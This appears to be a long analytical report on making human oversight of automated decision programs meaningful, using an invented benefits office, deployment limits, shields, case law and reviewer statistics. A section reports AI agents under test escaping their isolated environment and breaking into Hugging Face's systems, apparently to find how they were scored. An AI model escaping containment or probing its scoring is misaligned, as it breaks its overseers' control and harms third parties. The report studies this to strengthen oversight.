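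An office can go further and never show reviewers the program's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) proposes combining independent judgments by people and AI instead of giving people advice, and its full title claims that this "boosts human-AI accuracy". To see how it could, suppose a caseworker in the invented office decides all 500 claims without seeing the program's answers, and the caseworker's errors are independent of the program's. The two would disagree on 130 claims, including 40 of the program's 50 errors. If a second caseworker, also 80% accurate, decided those 130 without seeing either answer, the office would make 36 mistakes instead of the program's 50.

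The two caseworkers' errors would not be fully independent, because a claim that confuses one will often confuse the other, so the real gain would be smaller. They would also need a lot of time, about 210 hours a month at 20 minutes for each decision.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters judged whether sentences were factually correct, with different kinds of help from an AI assistant. Some saw only search results and the evidence the assistant had collected, without its conclusion. When the hidden conclusion was right, these raters were 79.3% accurate, compared with 71.3% in the baseline condition. When it was wrong, they did no worse than the baseline. Other kinds of help raised accuracy more when the assistant was right but lowered it when the assistant was wrong, so they did not improve accuracy overall. The invented office could likewise show a caseworker the admission date,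 the deadline and the relevant legal provision without the word "refuse".

Explanations have a poor record of improving people's decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study saw a grade for every characteristic, which showed them why the AI preferred an applicant, but they chose no better than people without AI.

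There is little evidence for training reviewers, though people often propose it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend teaching reviewers which errors to expect and how to notice when their attention fades, but they tested neither recommendation. Expertise alone may not be enough, since Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant. The warning in the Joint Research Centre's experiment suggests that telling people about a bias is a weak form of training. Practice on claims with known answers, followed by feedback, seems more promising because it would show caseworkers which errors they miss.

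An office can route to people only the claims on which the program is uncertain. In the same 33 hours a month, caseworkers in the invented office could spend 20 minutes on each of 100 claims. If those claims contained 30 of the 50 errors and caseworkers corrected 80% of them, they would fix 24. The other 20 errors would go out unreviewed. Many of these would be errors such as refusals of patients with no discharge date, because the rule that produces them does not flag them as uncertain.

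*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates something similar for SNAP, the American food-benefit programme. In the main version, the AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect, and reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags, so 64% of the detectable errors get corrected. When the reviewers' success rate drops to 60%, 17 jurisdictions reach the target for payment errors if staff review only flagged cases, and 24 do if ordinary review continues alongside. Ordinary review helps because it can find errors in cases the AI did not flag.

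The simulation is useful for planning, but it assumes the reviewers' success rate rather than measuring it. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that gave people and AI separate parts of a task from the start. The average effect was positive, at 0.22, but not statistically significant.

**Lighter workloads.** There is evidence that very short deadlines make people rely more on an algorithm, so an office has good reason not to set them. But that evidence doesn't show how many more errors caseworkers would catch with 20 minutes than with four. Mitchell and colleagues list breaks, rotation between tasks and shared shifts as remedies, but again didn't test them. An office could randomly assign claims to a four-minute or a 20-minute review and have a panel check the decisions in both groups. If caseworkers caught no more errors in the longer reviews, the hours would be better spent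 on hearings or on correcting the evaluation function.

### Review as a hearing

Besides correcting errors, another purpose of review is to give claimants a hearing, which some people would want even if it corrected none. The experiments above mostly measured accuracy, so they do not show whether review serves that second purpose.

A review designed to catch errors may not give the claimant a hearing. If two caseworkers independently decide a claim by reading the file, the office may make fewer mistakes, but the claimant has not spoken to anyone. A 20-minute telephone call gives the claimant a hearing, even if the original refusal was right. The office should therefore choose cases differently for each purpose. It could send uncertain claims and a random sample of the others to caseworkers to check for errors, and offer a hearing to everyone whose claim it intends to refuse.

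Hearings may also correct errors that file reviews cannot, because claimants can supply facts missing from the file. If these facts make caseworkers more accurate than the program at judging good cause, such claims would be the kind of case in which Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI do better together. To check, the office could tell a panel what each claimant said and ask it to judge the decisions made before and after the calls.

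## Do limits on deployment contain what earlier checks missed?

A deployment limit covers every decision a program makes, whereas a hearing can correct one wrongful refusal at a time. The limit can also reduce the harm from a fault that nobody has found yet.

### Limits on what a program may do

The simplest limit restricts the program to one kind of case. The invented benefits office could let its program decide only late claims worth less than 500 euros. The program would then never handle types of claim that nobody had tested it on, and no single mistake could cost a claimant more than 500 euros.

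A cap on the number of actions limits the harm from a program that suddenly goes badly wrong. The office receives about 24 disputed claims each working day. Suppose the program normally refuses seven of them, and a cap stops it after ten refusals in a day. A faulty program that refused every claim would stop on its first day, after refusing ten people.

Sending uncertain cases to a person deals with claims unlike those used in the search. The program would not flag the claims from hospital patients with no discharge date, but a separate check could send a caseworker every file that has an empty field or a combination of facts found in fewer than five of the 900 past claims.

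A fallback program takes over when the main one crashes, returns no answer or reaches a cap. It should be simple enough for people to check completely, which often makes it less accurate. If the officials' old handwritten rule decides 80% of disputed claims correctly, it would make 100 wrong decisions in a month as the fallback. Even if the main program's accuracy had fallen from 90% to 85%, switching to the old rule would lead to more wrong decisions. The office might do better with a fallback that provisionally pays small claims and leaves the rest for caseworkers.

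In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on software security, Ghanem (2026) combines several of these limits in an "action envelope". An accountable person defines in advance what a machine may do without approval. These actions must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate, and people audit them afterwards. The machine must wait for approval before taking any other action, and if the action cannot wait, the machine cannot take it.

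In the invented office, a wrongful refusal may lead to an eviction that back payments can't undo, while the office can usually recover a wrongful payment. The program could therefore pay claims on its own but need a caseworker's approval to refuse them. This limit is sensible, though it again relies on caseworkers to spot the wrong refusals.

### A shield, step by step

A runtime shield checks each action a program proposes and blocks any that would break a stated rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) shows how to build shields for programs that learn by trial and error. One of its examples is a program that learns to run a hot-water tank with as little energy as possible.

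The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and users draw off between 0 and 1. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Suppose the tank contains 95 litres, the valve has been closed for a while, and the program makes a harmful choice:

1. The program proposes to open the valve.
2. The shield considers the worst case. The valve would have to stay open for three seconds, with 2 litres a second coming in and nobody drawing any water. The level would rise to 97, 99 and then 101 litres.
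3. Closing the valve early would break the three-second rule, and leaving it open could make the tank overflow. Once the valve opens, no later choice is guaranteed to be safe.
4. The shield rejects the proposal and keeps the valve closed.
5. The program learns which action the shield carried out and what reward followed, and then makes its next choice.

The tank's level was still within the rules at 95 litres, so a check of the current level would have found nothing wrong, and the shield has to predict later levels instead. It lets the valve open only at 93 litres or below, because three seconds at 2 litres a second bring 93 litres to 99.

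The shield doesn't work all this out afresh each time. Before the program runs, an algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the environment chooses the flows and the system chooses the valve setting. It finds the set *W* of all states from which the system can stay safe whatever the environment does. During operation, the shield allows action *a* in state *g*, after observation *l*, only if

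*δ*(*g*, *l*, *a*) is in *W*

where *δ* gives the next state. The game for the tank has 602 states, and the computer built the shield in less than a second. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible: it blocks an action only if some behaviour that the model allows could lead to a violation.

Researchers tested shields in four kinds of simulation, including a car learning to drive around a block. The car with a shield never crashed and learned faster than the one without, which was still crashing at the end of the simulation. These are good results, but the rules were clear and the researchers had usable models of each simulated world.

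Alshiekh and colleagues say the main weakness is the need for such a model. If users could draw 3 litres a second, the tank might run dry despite the shield. In the underlying game, the system wins whenever something happens that the model rules out, so the proof guarantees nothing if the model is wrong. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) is part of later work on shields whose guarantees concern the probability of a violation.

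The invented office could use a shield to make sure nobody loses a payment before a hearing. Suppose a refusal takes effect 14 days after the letter goes out, but a hearing takes 21 days to arrange. A check on the day the payment stops would come too late, so the shield would hold back the letter until the hearing was less than 14 days away. The same shield would work with next month's program, because it depends only on the facts of the case and the proposed decision.

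Shielding is harder for the office than for the tank in one respect. Keeping the tank's valve closed at 95 litres does no harm, but neither paying nor refusing a claim is always harmless, so the office's shield may have to send the claim to a caseworker.

The office would also have to keep the shield running. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that a program trained behind a shield may never learn to avoid unsafe actions. If the office scored candidates with the shield in place, a program that proposed many unlawful refusals would lose no points for them and could be selected. The office should therefore count how often the shield overrides the program, and treat a sudden increase as a sign of a problem with the program or the data.

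### Trial runs, stages and expiry dates

In a trial run without effect, the new program decides live claims, but the office acts only on the old program's answers. This tests the new program on current claimants and the current database. To compare the two programs, the panel needs to judge only the claims on which they disagree, because when they agree, they are both right or both wrong. If they disagree on 40 of the 500 claims and the panel sides with the new program on 28, the new program makes 16 fewer mistakes than the old one. A trial run can't show how the new program's refusals affect households, because the office doesn't act on them.

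A staged release starts with a small share of real decisions. Suppose the new program decides 50 of a month's 500 claims and gets 40% of them wrong. An audit of all 50 would almost certainly reveal the problem, and 20 people would have received a wrong decision instead of 200. Small stages are much worse at revealing small faults, because among 50 claims the difference between a 10% and a 15% error rate is only two or three mistakes, which could easily be chance.

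An expiry date stops a program unless somebody renews it, which helps when the law or the claimants have changed since the program was put into use. If a new program turns out to be worse than the old one, the office can roll back to the old one. To do this, it needs the old code, files in the format that the code expects, and recent evidence that the old program still works.

### How Knight Capital's limits failed

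On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, made millions of unwanted trades in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the causes in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. Several kinds of limit played a part in the failure, though automated search did not.

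Knight had updated its order-routing software for a new stock exchange programme that began that day. It installed the new code on its eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one and nobody checked. The new code reused a setting that had once activated an old function. Knight had stopped using the function in 2003 without deleting it, and later moved the code that told the function when an order was complete. On the eighth server, the setting activated the old function, which kept sending orders after customers had received all the shares they asked for. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

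The staged release probably could not have exposed the fault, because the new exchange programme did not start until the last server was supposed to be ready. An internal system sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages.

The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop trading. The monitoring screen did not show the limits either. The final positions came to about $6.65 billion. At an even pace, they would have passed $2 million in under a second, too fast for a person watching the screen to enforce the limit.

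Staff made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused the old function to run on those too. Meanwhile, Knight stayed connected to the market. The SEC said Knight needed clear guidance for its technicians on when to disconnect a faulty system. It also found that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the episode.

An automatic stop would have reduced the loss even if nobody had understood the fault. An expiry date on the old function would also have helped, if it had required deleting the code.

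### EU rules for trading programs

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires investment firms to have most of the controls that Knight lacked. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, treats these rules as current.

Before using a trading algorithm, a firm must test it away from live trading, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise it. The firm must also set limits in advance on the number of financial instruments and markets the algorithm may trade in, the price, value and number of its orders, and the positions it may build up.

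During trading, automatic controls must block orders that are unusually large or priced outside a set range. Another control disables the system after a strategy has run a preset number of times, and the system stays off until a designated employee turns it back on. The trader in charge and a risk team that does not report to the trader must monitor trading as it happens, with alerts within five seconds.

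The firm also needs a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, though it cannot undo completed trades. A stop control in the invented office could likewise cancel only letters that had not gone out, so holding each refusal for 48 hours would let officials cancel about two days of refusals. Stopping can also do harm. The regulation requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, and the office would need enough caseworkers to keep people from waiting months for a payment after a stop.

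The regulation does not guarantee that the controls work. ESMA and national regulators examined firms' controls on outgoing orders in 2024, after a sudden 2022 market crash in the Nordic countries. Most firms had such controls, but ESMA found that the ways firms implemented and managed them were "not always robust".

According to the briefing, the rules still apply to a firm whose trader approves each order if an algorithm chose the price, quantity or timing. A firm that buys its algorithm from a supplier must also be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. Both points would matter to a public office. For example, a benefits office that ran its decision program on a company's cloud service would need to be able to suspend the program without the company's consent.

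### Agreeing on future changes in advance

A limit can also restrict how a program changes. American manufacturers of medical devices can use a predetermined change control plan for software that includes AI. Once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the plan as part of the original application, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without applying again, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains. Like other FDA guidance, the current *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) is not legally binding.

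Vecchione writes in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that a plan has three parts: a description of the planned changes, an explanation of how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and an assessment of their effects. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also covers when a change still requires a new application.

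If the invented office replaced its program every month, the council could approve such a plan once. But nobody can describe in advance the code that a search will return, so the plan would have to fix the evaluation function, the limits, and the tests each new program must pass. A regulator might reasonably consider such a plan too vague for a medical device.

Small permitted changes can also add up. ESMA warns trading firms about this and lists retraining a machine-learning component as a reason to consider testing again. If each of the office's monthly programs decided 2% of claims differently than the previous month's, then after a year as many as 24% of claims, or 120 of the 500, could be decided differently than under the approved program. The plan should therefore compare each new program with the one the council approved, as well as with last month's.

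### How quickly an audit notices a decline

Knight's computers could have counted the excess orders. The invented office has no computer that can count wrongful refusals, so people have to judge a sample of decisions, which takes time.

Suppose an independent panel audits a random 200 of the 500 decisions each month. At the usual error rate of 10%, it expects to find 20 mistakes, give or take some chance variation. A one-sided 5% test sets the alarm at 28 or more mistakes, so that it goes off in fewer than 5% of months if the error rate has not changed. False alarms would then occur in about 4% of months, or once every two years.

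Now suppose the error rate rises to 15%. The panel would find 30 mistakes on average, but it has only about a 68% chance of finding the 28 or more that set off the alarm in the first month. Meanwhile, 25 more people a month receive a wrong decision.

| New error rate | Chance of an alarm each month | Additional people wrongly treated each month | Average additional people by the end of the month of the alarm |
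|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 22% | 10 | about 45 |
| 15% | 68% | 25 | about 37 |
| 20% | 99% | 50 | about 51 |

A rise in the error rate to 12% harms more people before it is noticed than a rise to 15%, because it takes longer to detect. Auditing all 500 decisions would raise the chance of noticing a 15% error rate in the first month to about 95%. But the 25 people would already have received their letters, unless the office held the letters until the audit was complete.

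The alarm also does not identify the cause. If the new program is worse, going back to last month's version will probably help. But if a factory has closed and the office has many more first-time claimants, last month's version may do just as badly. The office can find out by running both programs on the claims it has just audited and comparing their mistakes.

### When agents leave the test environment

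Limits also matter during the search. The search runs candidate programs in an isolated environment so that they can't affect anything outside it or change the code that scores them.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. In METR's assessment, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them, not to steal the answers.

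The incident happened in a test of agents, not in a search for a decision program. A short benefits rule can't break into a computer system, but the language models that write candidate programs may work as agents with access to tools, and they also work towards a score. Hiding the evaluation function from such agents makes some kinds of reward hacking harder, but the incident suggests that capable agents may look for it. People therefore have to test and monitor isolation like any other limit.

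In the Hugging Face incident, a stop control was also of little use until someone knew it was needed. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) and press coverage of it, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them.

Ghanem argues that the power to halt a system must lie outside it, because an attacker who has compromised the system may also have compromised every check that runs on it. For the invented office, this means the search should not run on the machines that hold its scoring records, alarms or stop control. People who do not run the search should monitor what leaves its environment.

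### Harm within the permitted range

A program can do a great deal of harm while staying within the limits set on it. Knight Capital had a control that blocked orders priced too far from the market. The control did not apply to the 212 orders that started the failure, and even if it had, it would not have stopped a mistaken order at an ordinary price.

Suppose the invented office's program refuses seven claims a day, all under 500 euros. It never reaches the cap, the shield detects no broken rule, and the audit shows the usual 10% error rate. Yet the mistakes might fall mostly on people who find it hard to appeal, such as those with no fixed address. If 40 of the 50 monthly mistakes are wrongful refusals, the program wrongly refuses 480 claims a year without triggering an alarm. An audit that measured error rates for separate groups could reveal the pattern, but only if the records showed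 who has a fixed address.

Like formal proofs, limits on deployment cannot correct a bad specification. As Ghanem argues, someone with authority over the specification has to decide that it is wrong.

Stricter limits reduce this harm only by reducing what the program does. If the office halved the cap, the program would make fewer wrongful refusals, but caseworkers would have to decide more claims and would make mistakes of their own. The only limit that would prevent every wrongful refusal by the program is a ban on it refusing anyone.

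## How evaluators tell meaningful oversight from nominal oversight

The hypothetical benefits office relies on people to notice harm that the program's limits allow, unless it bans the program from refusing anyone. To find out whether those people correct wrong decisions, an evaluator needs criteria for judging whether they are in a position to do so, and a set of decisions whose right answers someone else has established.

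### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms. In their account, a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person meets four conditions:

- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
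- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
- Self-control: the person can decide on any of the available actions and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving suitable weight to other interests.

Options that have no effect, such as a stop button that doesn't work, don't give an overseer causal power. Sterz and colleagues call these pseudo-options. In the invented office, a "disagree" button would be a pseudo-option if a manager routinely reinstated the program's refusal. A button that required the caseworker to write a long justification would be unattractive but still a real option.

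An overseer's self-control depends on the job as well as the person. Watching over a fleet of driverless cars, for example, may be so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, and Sterz and colleagues count the resulting oversight as ineffective. An evaluator therefore has to examine both the job and the person doing it.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. An evaluator can also check whether it would be fair to blame the overseer for a mistake. If a caseworker had two minutes and no way to learn about the claimant's landlord, it would be unfair to blame her for a wrongful refusal, and she was probably not a safeguard against it.

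They also list 16 factors that help or hinder an overseer, some of which can do both. For example, having to explain decisions can make a reviewer more attentive but also less willing to override the system. Conflicting roles are another problem. A hiring manager who has to prevent unfairness and also invite only the best candidates may find the two duties clash, and so may a caseworker with a monthly savings target.

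The definition also applies to other roles. The board of the invented office has plenty of causal power, since no search can start until the board approves the evaluation function. But if none of its members can tell what the function leaves out, the board lacks epistemic access and its approval is nominal.

The weak point of the account is the word "enough", which Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave vague because a factory robot and an admissions system call for different kinds of power and knowledge. They don't try to settle how much effectiveness a given setting needs, so the evaluator has to. An evaluator who treats every missed error as proof that the reviewer did not know enough also risks circular reasoning. The conditions are more useful for explaining why a reviewer failed a test than as a substitute for the test.

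### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. After an amendment, this duty applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) count parts of public administration among the high-risk areas in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* The invented office would be unwise to rely on the argument, which a lawyer might make, that a five-line benefits rule is too simple to be an AI system.

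The article requires the provider to enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for faults, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system safely. Article 26 also requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support.

Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in this list, but little that directly matches fitting intentions, because the law regulates what people do rather than what they want. They also criticise the list for mixing very concrete items, such as a stop button, with very vague ones. The list doesn't mention understanding the system's inputs. This omission would matter in the invented office, where patients still in hospital were refused because of how the database stored a missing discharge date. A caseworker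 could interpret the word "refuse" perfectly without knowing this.

A more basic difficulty is that the article requires the provider to enable people to oversee the system, which the provider can do even if caseworkers never reverse a decision.

In Britain, Article 22A of the UK GDPR, which the Data (Use and Access) Act introduced, treats a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, explains its test in *Meaningful human involvement*. A person must be able to exercise real influence over the decision before it takes effect, and have the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. Applying the system's result without considering whether it was appropriate does not count as meaningful involvement. A caseworker who reopens a claim after the payment has stopped would not meet the test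 either, because the decision would already have taken effect.

In the ICO's view, people who design or configure a scoring model also don't count as human involvement, because they act long before any decision about a particular person. This is a problem for supporters of control through the objective. A board that approves the evaluation function might satisfy tracking and tracing for all 500 claims a month, but the law could still treat every decision as solely automated. The office handling the claims would then have to apply the legal safeguards for automated decisions, however good its objective was.

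In 2011, two American bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who could identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. According to the guidance, such challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence, and incentives were stronger when the challengers were separate from the developers. Even if banks now follow different guidance, this definition is useful to evaluators because it includes the challengers' incentives, which Article 14 leaves out.

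| Condition | EU AI Act | ICO's test | Effective challenge (2011) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Power to reverse outputs and stop the system; authority | Authority and discretion to alter the decision | Influence |
| Epistemic access | Understanding of limits and outputs; competence and training | Competence; consideration of whether the decision was appropriate | Competence |
| Self-control | Partly, through awareness of automation bias and freedom to disregard an output | Not named | Not named |
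| Fitting intentions | Little direct equivalent, though penalties give organisations a motive to comply | Not named | Incentives |

### How authorities apply these criteria

The ICO looked at employers that use automated recruitment tools, which typically score each candidate's fit for the job. Most employers told the regulator that the tools only supported their decisions, because a hiring manager reviewed the scores and chose who went through. The evidence suggested that in practice many decisions were solely automated.

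In the ICO's case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green and shows the manager their answers. The manager is trained to review everyone but concentrates on the green candidates, reads some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the manager has rubber-stamped those rejections and that they are solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked the button. In a contrasting example, a recruiter goes through every candidate's score and answers, can also consult their CVs, and then decides, which the ICO counts as meaningful involvement.

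Oversight of a single recruitment process can be meaningful for the people it accepts and nominal for the people it rejects, and an average over both groups would hide this. Suppose the program in the invented office pays 350 claims a month and refuses 150. If caseworkers spend five and a half minutes on each payment and 30 seconds on each refusal, the average is four minutes. An evaluator should compare the time caseworkers spend on refusals and on payments, and check whether they opened the file before confirming a refusal.

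The ICO's findings are good evidence of how oversight becomes nominal, but they don't show how common this is among employers generally. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel professionals in which 37% reported fully automating rejections. A company that sells background checks ran the survey, so the figure is only a rough indication.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reached a similar view in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) reports the committee as writing that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough, and that the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view not simply shaped by the system's output. Few existing arrangements would pass if officials took that literally, since most reviewers see the program's answer before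 forming their own view.

Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs real permission to act on that view and enough time to do so. He also points out that other people's power to act matters too. A claimant may not know that a program played a part in the decision, or may receive a general description of the system that doesn't explain their own case. An evaluator could call 50 people the office has refused and ask whether they knew about the program, what reason they were given and how they would challenge the decision.

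The committee's recommendations include an AI bill and an independent oversight body, but they do not bind the government. The deadline for a response passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

The ride-hailing company Uber received the largest penalty so far for missing human involvement. The Dutch data protection authority fined it €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the CNIL, France's data protection authority. A human rights group had complained to the CNIL in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers, and the Dutch authority handled the case because Uber's main European establishment is in the Netherlands.

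Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems tracked driving behaviour and customer ratings, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. Uber temporarily blocked accounts that the systems flagged for suspected fraud and permanently removed drivers whose ratings stayed low. The Dutch data protection authority found no human intervention in these decisions, which cost drivers their income from the platform. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists Article 22 of the GDPR, on automated decisions, and Article 13, on what organisations must tell people about their data.

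Uber disputes the findings. Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* dates the decision to 17 August 2026 and reports that the company said it would appeal. Uber says its policies include human reviews, suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and it never automated permanent deactivations. It also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, with 126 deactivated in Europe over low ratings in 2021.

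That figure can also count against the company. Spending 20 minutes on each of those 126 cases would have taken one person 42 hours over the year, so cost is a poor excuse for leaving them to a computer, if that is what happened. There may have been far more temporary suspensions for suspected fraud.

By the authority's account, the case is easy to judge because nobody took part in the decisions. It gives evaluators little help with cases where a person signs off but has no effect on the decision. But the dispute does show what records an organisation needs. A written policy that promises human review does not prove that a person looked at a particular driver's account. To prove that, Uber would need logs of who opened the account, when, what they saw and how often they decided against the system. The invented office should keep the same records for each refusal.

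### Checklists and experiments

An auditor could turn Article 14 into a list of questions. Langer, Lazar and Baum give example questions, such as whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias, whether the overseer has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. Standards bodies are still working out how organisations should show that they comply.

Checklists take little effort and are enough to find obvious omissions. If the invented office has no way to hold back a letter, an auditor can find that out without an experiment. But the office could pass every item on the list and still send out all 50 wrong decisions each month. The list could also grow indefinitely, because an auditor can always ask for another detail about the overseer's skills or working hours.

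Evaluators can instead test the oversight itself. Langer and colleagues describe studies in which overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether the overseers detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Researchers could also compare designs, such as two ways of explaining the output. These studies need people trained in experimental methods, and results from one setting may not apply in another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the studies, for instance after a software update or a change of staff.

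Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. That would save money, but I think it would miss organisations with nominal oversight and good paperwork, because their checklist results are clear. Auditors should therefore also run experiments at a random sample of organisations with perfect scores.

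They also warn that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation can always defend its choice afterwards as the best possible. The remedy is to set the standard before testing. The invented office could commit in writing to stop counting case review as a safeguard if caseworkers find fewer than 50 of 100 known errors, or if review increases the total number of mistakes.

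*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. It describes three levels of ambition. At the least demanding level, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. At the next, the person detects the system's errors and decides whether to override them. At the most demanding, the person intervenes on wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, up to the point where person and system together do better than either alone.

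They also distinguish at least three layers of oversight. Real-time overseers deal with single outputs, systemic overseers look at patterns over days or weeks and can have the system redesigned, and compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. The layers have to pass information to each other. An evaluator in the invented office could take the last ten faults caseworkers reported and check how many led to a change in the evaluation function and how long each change took.

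Gaube and colleagues' framework includes a template for recording who oversees what, with which tools and powers. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it helped them see that two people had formal responsibility and that each might leave the work to the other. But the template is more like a thorough checklist than an experiment, and the trial did not measure whether using it reduced harm. They list the evaluation of oversight among the open problems.

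An evaluator can use the conditions for monitoring and intervention to work out why a reviewer missed something. Monitoring requires that the relevant information is available and that the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervention requires someone who is able to act and an action that is feasible at that moment.

Suppose an evaluator asks each of ten caseworkers in the invented office to review a decision refusing a patient who is still in hospital, and eight confirm it. The evaluator then interviews those eight and finds that five had not noticed the missing discharge date, two had noticed but thought a clerk had forgotten to enter it, and one had understood but believed that only a manager could reverse a refusal. A warning on the screen would help the first five. The next two need to learn what an empty field means, and the last needs clearer authority. A training course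 for all eight would leave most of these problems unsolved.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, an idea from the psychology of perception. This lets evaluators separately assess how well a reviewer can tell wrong decisions from right ones and how readily the reviewer overrides decisions. An override rate combines the two.

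The evaluator needs two numbers. The hit rate *H* is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer overturns. The false alarm rate *F* is the share of right decisions that the reviewer overturns. The reviewer's sensitivity is then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, and 16% gives about −1. A reviewer who overturns right and wrong decisions equally often has a *d*′ of 0, which means they tell the two apart no better than chance.

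Suppose two reviewers in the invented office each check a month's 500 decisions, 50 of which are wrong. Reviewer A overturns 60% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the right ones. Reviewer B overturns 15% of all decisions at random.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions overturned | 30 of 50 | 7.5 of 50 |
| Right decisions overturned | 45 of 450 | 67.5 of 450 |
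| Total overrides | 75 | 75 |
| Sensitivity (*d*′) | about 1.5 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 65 | 110 |

A and B both have an override rate of 15%, so readers of a monthly report that gave only this rate could not tell that A has skill and B has none. A's sensitivity is *z*(0.60) − *z*(0.10) = 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53.

Yet the office would make fewer mistakes without either reviewer. A corrects 30 wrong decisions but changes 45 right ones to wrong, which raises the number of mistakes from 50 to 65. The program is right nine times as often as it is wrong, so a reviewer reduces mistakes only if their hit rate is more than nine times their false alarm rate. A's hit rate is six times A's false alarm rate. At these rates, A would reduce mistakes only if the program got more than one decision in seven wrong.

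The office could make better use of A without extra training. Of the 150 refusals, 40 are wrong. If A reviewed only refusals and kept the same rates, 24 people would get a payment they were wrongly denied, and 11 would get one they should not have. Total mistakes would fall from 50 to 37.

A could also override less readily, stepping in only in the clearest cases. At the best threshold, the statistical model behind *d*′ predicts about 13 corrections and 6 spoiled decisions, leaving about 44 mistakes. This assumes that how clear the cases look to A follows a normal curve for wrong decisions and another with the same spread for right ones, which may not be true of real files.

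A high *d*′ alone does not show that oversight is meaningful, so an evaluator should also report the hit rate, the false alarm rate and the number of mistakes with and without review. The evaluator should show wrongful refusals and wrongful payments separately, since few people think they matter equally. *d*′ also cannot be calculated directly when either rate is 0% or 100%, because *z* has no finite value there. With small samples, evaluators commonly correct for this by adding half a case to each count.

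### What seeded errors can show

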